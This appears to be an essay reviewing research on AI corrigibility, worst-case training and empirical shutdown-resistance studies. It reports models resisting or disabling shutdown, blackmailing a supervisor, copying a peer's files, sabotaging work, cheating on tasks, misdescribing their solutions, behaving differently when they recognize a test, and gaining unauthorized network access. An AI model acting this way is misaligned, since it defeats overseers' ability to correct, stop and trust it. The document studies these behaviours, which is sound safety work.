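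The average part allows failures to be concentrated in rare episodes. With the same numbers, the courier acts without approval at most 1 percent of the time, but it could still skip approval in exactly the one episode in 100,000 in which the operator would have said no. To ensure that it skips approval in at most 10 percent of those episodes, the margin Δ₁, which plays the same role as a penalty for ignoring requests, would have to be 100,000. The worst-case part is hard to establish from ordinary data. Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the standard machine-learning problem of data coverage and generalization, but that problem is most of the difficulty in rare, high-stakes states.

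The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. The margins must also outweigh everything that a change now could do to later rewards. Nayebi calculates that this is possible only if γ is below about 1/3, unless developers cap the rewards. The theorem's conditions appear to lower that limit to about 1/11, because a larger weight on avoiding irreversible effects requires larger weights on everything ranked above it. An agent with so low a γ hardly plans ahead. The bound also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each round. With γ = 0.09, it is about 17,000 times looser over five rounds than the term for a single round.

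### Making the choice to obey an everyday one

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), the agent chooses, along with every action, whether to accept or refuse any shutdown or change of goal that people request while it is acting. Refusing takes no effort, so the agent has no reason to disable the off switch. Its reward for an action is the value the action would have if the agent refused all such requests, plus a fixed bonus if the agent accepts them. Because the agent also considers only its immediate reward, it picks the same action it would pick under the original goal, but accepts correction.

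Hudson's theorems are about optimal policies, but the size of the bonus suggests how much error the design could tolerate. Refusing loses exactly the bonus, so if the bonus is 1, an agent whose average loss per decision is at most 0.01 can refuse in at most 1 percent of decisions. A larger bonus lowers this limit without changing which action is best for the task. The agent also decides at every step whether to accept correction, not only when a request arrives, so it practices this decision throughout ordinary training. Its average performance is therefore evidence about its obedience, at least when it can't foresee a request. A courier that sees the operator walking toward it is in a rare state again, and all its refusals could occur there.

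Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the modified goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 percent of cases with the ordinary goal and 1 percent with the modified goal. They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, so accepting shutdown didn't make them behave well in other respects.

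Small errors might matter less if a nearly corrigible agent helped people correct it. Christiano has argued that corrigibility is a broad basin of this kind, in which training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown pulls an agent back toward corrigible behavior. *The Veto Variable* (2026) finds no result that settles whether this is right, and notes that earlier guarantees of safe interruptibility apply only to particular learning algorithms and only in the limit of training. Even in such a basin, people have to notice an error before they can correct it, and a courier may show no sign of one until it first receives a real stop request.

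## Training for the worst case instead of the average

An agent trained to do well on average can still choose badly in rare situations. A developer could instead aim for near-optimal behavior in every situation by repeatedly looking for the ones where the agent does worst and training it more on those.

### Two training aims

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare two aims for an agent that has to act in many environments, such as mazes with different layouts. Maximum expected value, the usual aim of reinforcement learning, is the highest possible average reward over a fixed mix of environments. Minimax expected regret is the smallest possible regret when an adversary that knows the policy can choose any mix. If V(π; Λ) is the average value of policy π over a mix Λ, and G(π; Λ) is its regret, the two aims are:

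maximize V(π; Λ_train)

minimize the largest G(π; Λ) over all mixes Λ

The regret over a mix of environments is the average of the regrets in each one, so the adversary can't do better than to choose the single environment where the policy's regret is highest.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use these aims to study goal misgeneralization. They call an environment distinguishing if an agent could pursue a rival goal perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. In a non-distinguishing environment, such as a CoinRun level with the coin at the far end, every optimal way to pursue the rival goal is also optimal for the intended one.

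### An example with two environments

Suppose the courier works on a single street and earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers to the address on the label. In the usual environment the parcel is for the last house, and in the unusual one it is for the middle house. A courier that ignores labels and always drives to the last house succeeds in the usual environment and fails in the unusual one. One parcel in 1,000 is for the middle house during training, but half are after deployment.

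| Courier | Regret, last house | Regret, halfway house | Average in training | Average after deployment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads labels, never drops a parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores labels | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reads labels, drops 1 parcel in 200 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With ε = 0.01, all three couriers are near-optimal on average in training, and the one that ignores labels scores better than the clumsy one. But the courier that ignores labels has a maximum regret of 1, so it fails the minimax test by a wide margin. An adversary would send it only parcels for the halfway house, and it would earn no reward until it learned to read the label.

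### What Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove

Their first theorem applies when total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If distinguishing environments make up a share α ≤ ε of training, some policy is near-optimal on average in training and still pursues the rival goal after deployment. The proof constructs such a policy.

1. Take a policy that pursues the rival goal perfectly everywhere. Where several such policies exist in a distinguishing environment, take one that loses more than C of the intended reward.
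2. In non-distinguishing environments, this policy loses nothing.
3. In distinguishing environments, it loses at most 1. Its average loss in training is at most α, and so at most ε.
4. If distinguishing environments make up a share β of deployment, it loses more than βC there on average.

The condition α ≤ ε is the same threshold at which the ε/p bound on a single choice stops ruling anything out. Like that bound, the theorem shows only what could happen, not that training will find the bad policy.

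By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is within ε of the best average reward under every deployment mix.

1. The deployment mix is one of the mixes that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its largest regret.
2. The agent can see which environment it is in, so a single policy could behave optimally in all of them. The smallest possible value of the largest regret is therefore 0.
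3. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε under any mix.

The proof doesn't depend on the rival goal, so developers don't have to guess what it is. If the adversary finds only mixes within δ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

Minimax regret over environments still doesn't guarantee near-optimal behavior in every state, because the regret in each environment is an average over what happens there. If stop requests arrive by chance during ordinary deliveries, the adversary can't isolate them, and a wrong response hardly affects the courier's regret. The guarantee covers these requests only if developers make "stop requested" a separate environment.

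### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues put a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid to find out what training does in practice.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. Most training mazes have the cheese in the top left corner, so the rival goal is to go there.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the rival goal is to reach the dish.
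- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. The distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and there the same habit wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000, the same frequency as the courier's stop requests, to 1 in 10. They then tested each agent on distinguishing mazes.

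The standard method, domain randomization, trains the agent on mazes drawn at random from the mix. The researchers compared it with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the stored mazes, such as by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these alterations could add to the distinguishing mazes ACCEL had already found but couldn't create the first one.

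Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned in a maze minus what it earns there now. For comparison, the researchers also used a maze-solving algorithm to calculate the best possible reward exactly. Developers couldn't calculate this for most real tasks.

| Maze | Share of distinguishing mazes that domain randomization needed | Regret-based training |
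|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | all methods succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | ACCEL succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomization with the practical estimate |

With exact regret, ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every share above zero. At the lowest share, 200 million steps of training would sample only about 16 distinguishing mazes, so rarity alone didn't make the method fail. It had to sample a few of these mazes, detect that the agent was losing reward in them and generate more.

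Each of the other regret-based methods failed to find a minimax policy when the share of distinguishing mazes in training was too low, and the mouse pursued the rival goal. In Keys and Chests, the failures came from the practical estimate of regret. The mouse rarely opened many chests by luck in a distinguishing maze, so its best past reward was low and the method underestimated its regret. Even some fairly successful agents failed to get the cheese in certain positions. When the training mix contained no distinguishing mazes, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could create them.

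Longer training on the average helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 1 in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Those methods took about twice as long per run because they also tried out mazes they might not use.

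The result also depended on how easily the network could detect the dish's position, which the researchers had deliberately repeated six times in the mouse's input. When they gave it only once, every method, including domain randomization, became fairly robust even at low shares. So ordinary training can still succeed when α is small, but that depends on which goal the network learns more readily.

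### Searching for failures

Regret-based training is a form of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train the system on them. Adversarial training became popular with image classifiers in the 2010s, after researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole environments and called it unsupervised environment design.

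The results depend on what the adversary searches for. If it minimizes the agent's reward, it will choose environments where no agent could succeed. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80 percent of the stored mazes for most training mixes, compared with about 18 percent of the usual corner mazes. The agents learned so little that they did badly even in ordinary mazes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains why an adversary that maximizes regret avoids this problem. In an unsolvable environment the best policy fails too, so the agent's regret is low. The highest regret comes from tasks that are hard but possible.

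According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), if the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the agent can solve every solvable environment. But computing exact regret requires the optimal policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments and instead favors tasks that the agent solves some of the time but hasn't mastered. This may be a good way to teach skills, but a courier that ignores labels never succeeds with the halfway house, so the method could overlook the environment the courier needs for training.

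A search is also limited to environments that the developers can create. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals cannot be distinguished in any of these environments, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. A real opportunity to take over is likely to be an environment that the developers can't create.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

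If an agent can't practice for a rare state, it might still recognize the state as unfamiliar and ask a person what to do. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this, with a guarantee that limits the total risk of catastrophe. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies, checks some of its decisions with a mentor at random, and gives less weight to candidates whose choices differ from the mentor's. Before it takes the action a candidate selects, it looks for a similar past case in which the mentor chose the same action, and it asks the mentor if it finds none.

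Suppose the courier has seen its mentor make deliveries only on quiet streets. When an operator first shouts at it to stop, its candidate policy may be to keep driving. But the courier has no record of the mentor driving past someone shouting, so it asks the mentor, who stops.

Over T decisions, the courier's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million decisions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, one feature gives an extra risk of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, while ten features give an extra risk of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions. A realistic description of a street would need far more than ten features, so the guarantee is mainly evidence that safe learning is possible in principle.

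*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. Some earlier work compared the two only in situations that the agent had reached. By that standard, an agent that had caused an irreversible catastrophe could count as optimal from then on.

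These guarantees assume that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the far end of the level, then moved the coin and let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with moved coins.

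Letting the agent ask questions when it was unsure of its next action improved its score. But it asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better, probably because some of the questions came early enough to be useful. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked only about as well as asking at random.

To estimate what a good strategy could achieve, the researchers then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. The first, which received the game's images, asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the original agent's internal representation of the image. It asked less often when the coin was present than when it was absent, and it asked mostly near ledges.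 Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent doesn't represent the coin at all. Its training never required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. A courier trained only on deliveries may likewise fail to distinguish an operator from a passer-by.

### When the reward is wrong about the rare state

Worst-case training makes an agent do well in rare states, as measured by its reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this reward reliably favors the intended goal in distinguishing environments, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

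The original courier's reward, which favors ignoring stop requests, doesn't meet this assumption. If "stop requested" is its own environment, keeping the largest regret to 0.01 requires the courier to ignore at least 99 percent of requests, as near-optimality in every state did, and keeping it at 0 requires the courier to ignore them all. An adversary that selects for high regret would treat stop requests as a compliant courier's main weakness and fill its training with them.

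A poor regret estimate could delay this. If the courier has never ignored a request, its best past reward in that environment is 0, so the practical estimate from the maze experiments would also be 0. But if it drove on by accident even once, the estimate would rise to 1, and the adversary would start sending it requests.

Adding a penalty for ignoring requests can reverse the outcome. With a penalty of 2, driving on earns −1 and stopping earns 0, so a courier whose largest regret is 0.01 must stop at least 99 percent of the time. Guaranteeing the same with an average regret of 0.01 required a penalty of 100,001. But with a penalty of 0.5, driving on still earns 0.5 more than stopping, so the courier must ignore at least 98 percent of requests. Under worst-case training, a modest error in the reward for a rare state can therefore determine what the agent does there.

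Worst-case training makes premise 2 of the power-seeking argument true of any rare choice that developers include as an environment. If the reward also favors avoiding shutdown, as premise 3 claims most goals do, the agent will avoid shutdown. Training for the average might have left such an agent compliant because it lacked practice. Developers have good reason to train for the worst case if they are confident in their reward for rare states, but otherwise doing so may make their agent more dangerous.

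Asking for help avoids part of this problem. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes a reward and learns only from what its mentor does, so a mentor who stops for operators teaches it to stop. The agent's behavior then depends on the mentor's judgment and on its own ability to notice when it should ask.

### Whether the worst case is the right standard

Worst-case reasoning makes most sense when somebody is looking for the agent's weak points. If the courier hands its parcel to anyone in a yellow jacket, a thief who discovers this will wear one every day, however rare yellow jackets were in training. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper can read every message, because a system that is secure against such an eavesdropper is also secure against weaker ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that only policies within ε of the minimax optimum are within ε of the best average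 under every possible mix of environments, so a developer who wants that protection against any change in the mix needs one of these policies.

The common objection that worst-case guarantees are unattainable in machine learning is true of absolute performance, since no courier can deliver across a collapsed bridge. Regret is a fairer measure because it compares the agent with the best that any policy could do. The second theorem shows that zero regret is possible in principle, but it assumes that the agent can see which environment it is in.

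Suppose the courier can't distinguish genuine stop requests from pranks. Ignoring a genuine request earns a delivery worth 1 but carries a penalty of 10, so it earns 9 less than stopping. Stopping for a prank loses a delivery worth 1. If the courier stops with probability q, its regret is 9(1 − q) for genuine requests and q for pranks. The larger of these is smallest at q = 0.9, where both equal 0.9, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 0.9.

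This guarantee can worsen average performance. If 999 requests in 1,000 are pranks, a courier that ignores them all loses an average of 0.009 per request, while the minimax courier loses 0.9. The minimax courier also has no reason to reduce its regret below 0.9 in any other environment, so it could drop 90 percent of its ordinary parcels without raising its largest regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to refinements of the minimax rule that could address it.

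In some problems, an agent can't guarantee even moderate regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Its best worst-case policy is to toss a coin, which gives an expected loss of half the difference between the two outcomes. The agent can avoid this loss by asking a mentor who knows which action is better.

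Low regret may also be the wrong target. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that regret, the shortfall from the optimum, can't distinguish a disappointing result from a catastrophe. They propose two other reference points, both measured by what people want. Baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, roughly what would remain without everything people have done to improve their surroundings. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from baseline value toward orthogonal value. They don't use the worst possible value as the lower point because it describes a malicious agent, and the usual concern is an agent that causes harm as a side effect of pursuing something else.

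Marklund and colleagues average performance over the designer's uncertainty about the world, so a rare disaster could still have little effect on the result. But a developer could apply their reference points to one environment at a time. Suppose a city is worth 100 without the courier and 0 if its contents were arranged at random. In one environment, the best possible courier would raise the city's value to 200, and the actual courier raises it to 105. In another, the best possible courier would raise it to 101, and the actual one reduces it to 10. The courier's regret is 95 in the first environment and 91 in the second. An adversary that maximizes regret would concentrate on the first, where the courier does some good, and neglect the second, where it destroys 90 percent of the city's value.

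## How language models behave in rare high-stakes tests

The power-seeking theorems and the bounds on regret do not establish what existing language models do when somebody tries to switch them off. Researchers have studied this by staging the rare situation and counting how often a model resists, and by running the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolating to cases too rare to appear in their sample.

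### Palisade's shutdown tests

In 2025, the AI safety organization Palisade Research gave language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model that complied would leave its work unfinished. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer more problems anyway.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the published version of these tests, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues examined thirteen leading models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when told to comply even if it couldn't finish its task,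 and in 2 percent when told that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a higher maximum of 97 percent for Palisade's tests with an explicit instruction not to interfere. Palisade varied the instruction's wording and its place in the prompt, which may explain the difference. In December 2025, Palisade moved the test from a simulated computer to a robot. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the robot sometimes resisted shutdown even though its instructions allowed it.

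Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the math test in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* to find out why models resist. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. A model that looked around first and then complied counted as a failure. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions.

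| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Asking for the next problem will trigger a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the problems, and asking for the next one is the way to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting all the answers | 100% |

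OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every one of 500 runs under each of the last three conditions.

This pattern is what we would expect from the action gap if the model's goal is to finish the problems. It would lose the whole task by shutting down partway through, but nothing by shutting down afterwards. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority changes what counts as doing the job well, much as the penalty for ignoring the operator did for the courier. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the runs with advance notice, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress.

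Gemini's reasoning also often showed uncertainty about what the task was. In 33 percent of the failures under the original instructions, it included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures with advance notice, but the same question appeared in 89 percent of them. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room, where a player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game may well assume that the voice is part of the puzzle.

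Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, even in the DeepMind environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda take this as further evidence that wording matters a great deal. They warn that resistance could return in a modified environment or a larger sample. They classify the problem as an accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

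### Blackmail, replacement and other models

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* gave models a stronger reason to resist. In one scenario, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

Persistence at a task doesn't fully explain this behavior. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports that most of the models it tested still turned to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad. Others doubted the claims about the replacement or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic couldn't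 determine how much of this came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the setup.

However, Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that a Google DeepMind team later traced most such behavior to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The team noted that business users almost never write such prompts.

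*SchemeArena* (2026) describes tests that varied goals and pressure separately. Even with neither, four older models schemed in 22 to 32 percent of cases. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rates to between 74 and 81 percent, while pressure alone had only a modest effect.

The results of a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz are harder to explain by goals or self-preservation. In the design Kahn describes, a model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained it, and doing this job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts didn't ask the model to protect its peer or stress the importance of any goal, but all seven models tested sometimes protected the peer. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a history of good cooperation with the peer, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the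 peer's files to another server in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task.

The presence of a peer also affected how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials with a peer and 1 percent without one. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for preservation.

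Misbehavior is much less common in tests designed to resemble ordinary work. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* (2026) introduces Gram, a system in which one AI model simulates a coding or research job and observes what another model does. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of these simulations, and in up to 8 percent when the simulating model tried to provoke them. In one scenario, the model summarized a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sabotaged the work in 6.2 percent of runs. The rate fell to 0.2 percent when the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the numbers that define it.

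The same team also built "honeypots", realistic tasks that include an opportunity a misaligned model would be likely to take. They gave Gemini models real work on the company's safety code, including programs that monitor models like them. No model sabotaged the code or otherwise schemed without special prompting. The researchers also tested prompts that encouraged the models to act independently or reason about their situation, but gave them no hidden goal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed under these conditions, and only with two of the ten prompts.

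### What the resistance means

It is harder to determine why a model resists than how often it does. It may value its own survival, persist with a task that shutdown would interrupt, or misunderstand what the user wants. The math test mostly supports the last two explanations, and Palisade's researchers have attributed much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task. The spreadsheet test fits self-preservation better, because the threat of deletion accounted for most of the difference in behavior. But the DeepMind team found that Gemini often plays along when it recognizes a scenario as fictional, and a threat of deletion strongly suggests a story about a rebellious AI.

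*Existential Indifference* describes a more direct test of self-preservation, designed by Migliarini and colleagues (2026). A model decides whether a company should replace its current AI system with a new one, once in the role of the current system and once as the candidate. Exaggerating the cost of switching in the first role but dismissing the same cost in the second counts as self-preservation bias. A model biased only against disruptive upgrades should give the same answer in both roles. Still, a biased choice doesn't prove a motive, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes about its own test, in which a model chooses between staying on and stopping.

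For safety, it may not matter much whether models want to survive. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post argues that a model that resists shutdown because it would stop the current task is following the logic of instrumental convergence. The model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because in each conversation it can work out that staying on would help with whatever goal it has. One of the researchers replies that a model that adopts the goal it is given is very different from one with its own goal that carries over between contexts. Developers could tell the first kind of model in plain language which constraints override its goal, and the researcher expects better models to understand such statements more reliably.

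Instructions written in advance might not cover the rare situation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda could rewrite theirs after they saw how Gemini failed. The courier's developers could write instructions for stop requests if they thought of them, but not for a situation nobody had imagined. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that their clarified instructions are a patch for one environment, not a general solution.

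Thorstad makes four objections to using the Palisade results as evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when doing so would cause a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, the results came from a single study of a single task, most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from Grok 4, and the DeepMind rerun eliminated resistance in three models. The 2026 studies have since weakened the objection about a single task. The objection about harm still stands, because the math test can't show whether a model that refuses to abandon math problems would stop if it understood that people would otherwise die.

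### Whether more capable models behave better

According to Premise 2, competence in common situations carries over to rare ones. If good behavior carried over too, models that are better at ordinary tasks should resist shutdown less, but the results are mixed.

Several findings suggest that more capable models behave worse. Before the researchers clarified the instructions in Palisade's study, the three most capable models resisted shutdown the most. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* summarizes 2023 questionnaires in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals. Models with more training on human feedback were also more inclined to avoid shutdown. The DeepMind team found more reasoning about scheming in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5, and reports that excessive pursuit of goals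 appears to grow with capability. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* finds a greater ability to scheme, which does not show a greater inclination to do so.

Palisade's measure also mixes willingness to resist shutdown with the ability to do it. A weaker model that tries to avoid shutdown and fails counts as compliant, so resistance can seem to grow with capability even if all the models are equally willing to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's stricter measure avoids this problem, but they applied it to only three models.

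Anthropic's recent results are more favorable to capable models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports its safety tests, describes the model as less aligned than more capable recent models in the Opus and Mythos classes. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioral audit. But the trend isn't uniform. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview and sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal activity indicates that it recognizes these actions as transgressions while it carries them out, so better understanding isn't enough to prevent them.

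These are overall alignment results, so they don't measure how often each model would resist shutdown. They reflect training choices as well as capability, since developers add safety training as their models improve. In *SchemeArena*, the four models schemed at similar rates when given an explicit goal, even though they differed greatly in size. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview needed much less prompting to scheme than Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A model's score on ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a staged emergency.

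### When a model recognizes the test

A staged test is good evidence only if a model would behave similarly in a real situation. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results from its blackmail scenarios and two similar sets of scenarios. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it recognized many other tests without saying so.

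Models have come to recognize tests more often since then. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which investigators used interpretability tools to examine models' internal activity. They found signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices in 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

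A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that encourages cheating. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the model's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results tentative.

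Even occasional differences of this kind can invalidate a test. Suppose the courier recognizes 99 of every 100 staged stop requests as tests and complies with those, but defies any request it believes is real. An evaluator would see it defy 1 percent of requests, while an operator on the street would see it defy every one.

Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that reasoning about being tested made a model take fewer covert actions. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a test of its abilities. The Gram results show both effects. Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognized a test, but sometimes it concluded that the test was about deception and tried to pass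 it. In such cases, the rate of unsafe behavior in staged tests overestimates the danger.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty these incidents had created.

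Models may also consider how their answers will affect later training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, described resisting shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". This is a reassuring reason to comply in a test, but it might not apply to a shutdown request that the model believed nobody would train on.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment results, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

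More realistic tests help to some extent. DeepMind's honeypots rarely made Gemini suspicious, because the tasks were real. But working on safety code gives a model a chance to weaken a monitor, not to take over a company or a country, and developers can't safely stage those larger opportunities.

### What a clean record can show

The alternative is to sample ordinary use and estimate how common failures could be. The simplest tool is the rule of three. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and failures are independent, the chance that n conversations contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 percent:

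(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n conversations without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent for Gemini, based on 1,000 compliant runs under the clarified instructions, and 0.6 percent for o3 and o4-mini, based on 500 runs each. These results are useful for one test, but such rates would be far too high for a serious failure in a widely used product.

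OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them had one conversation a week and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be about 1,200 failures a week. A test of a million conversations would have a 37 percent chance of finding no failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million, a developer would need 3 million conversations without a failure. To show with the same confidence that failures average at most one a week, the developer would need 3.6 billion, which is three weeks of all users' conversations.

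The rule limits how often the rare situation and the bad response occur together. If the courier completes a million episodes without defying a stop request, that rate is at most about 3 in a million. Stop requests come in 10 of every million episodes, so the courier could still defy up to about 30 percent of them. After 100,000 episodes without defiance, the limit would be 300 percent, which rules nothing out. As with the limit on regret, dividing by the probability of the rare state makes the limit much weaker.

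The rate of incidents Anthropic found depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. It found four in about 481 million transcripts, or fewer than one in 100 million, but most of those transcripts came from settings where such an incident was unlikely. The company had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That is about one in 47,000, or roughly 2,500 times the overall rate.

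The rule also assumes the evaluator notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6/n. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions, so peralice initially thought a grader had wrongly accused it of cheating.

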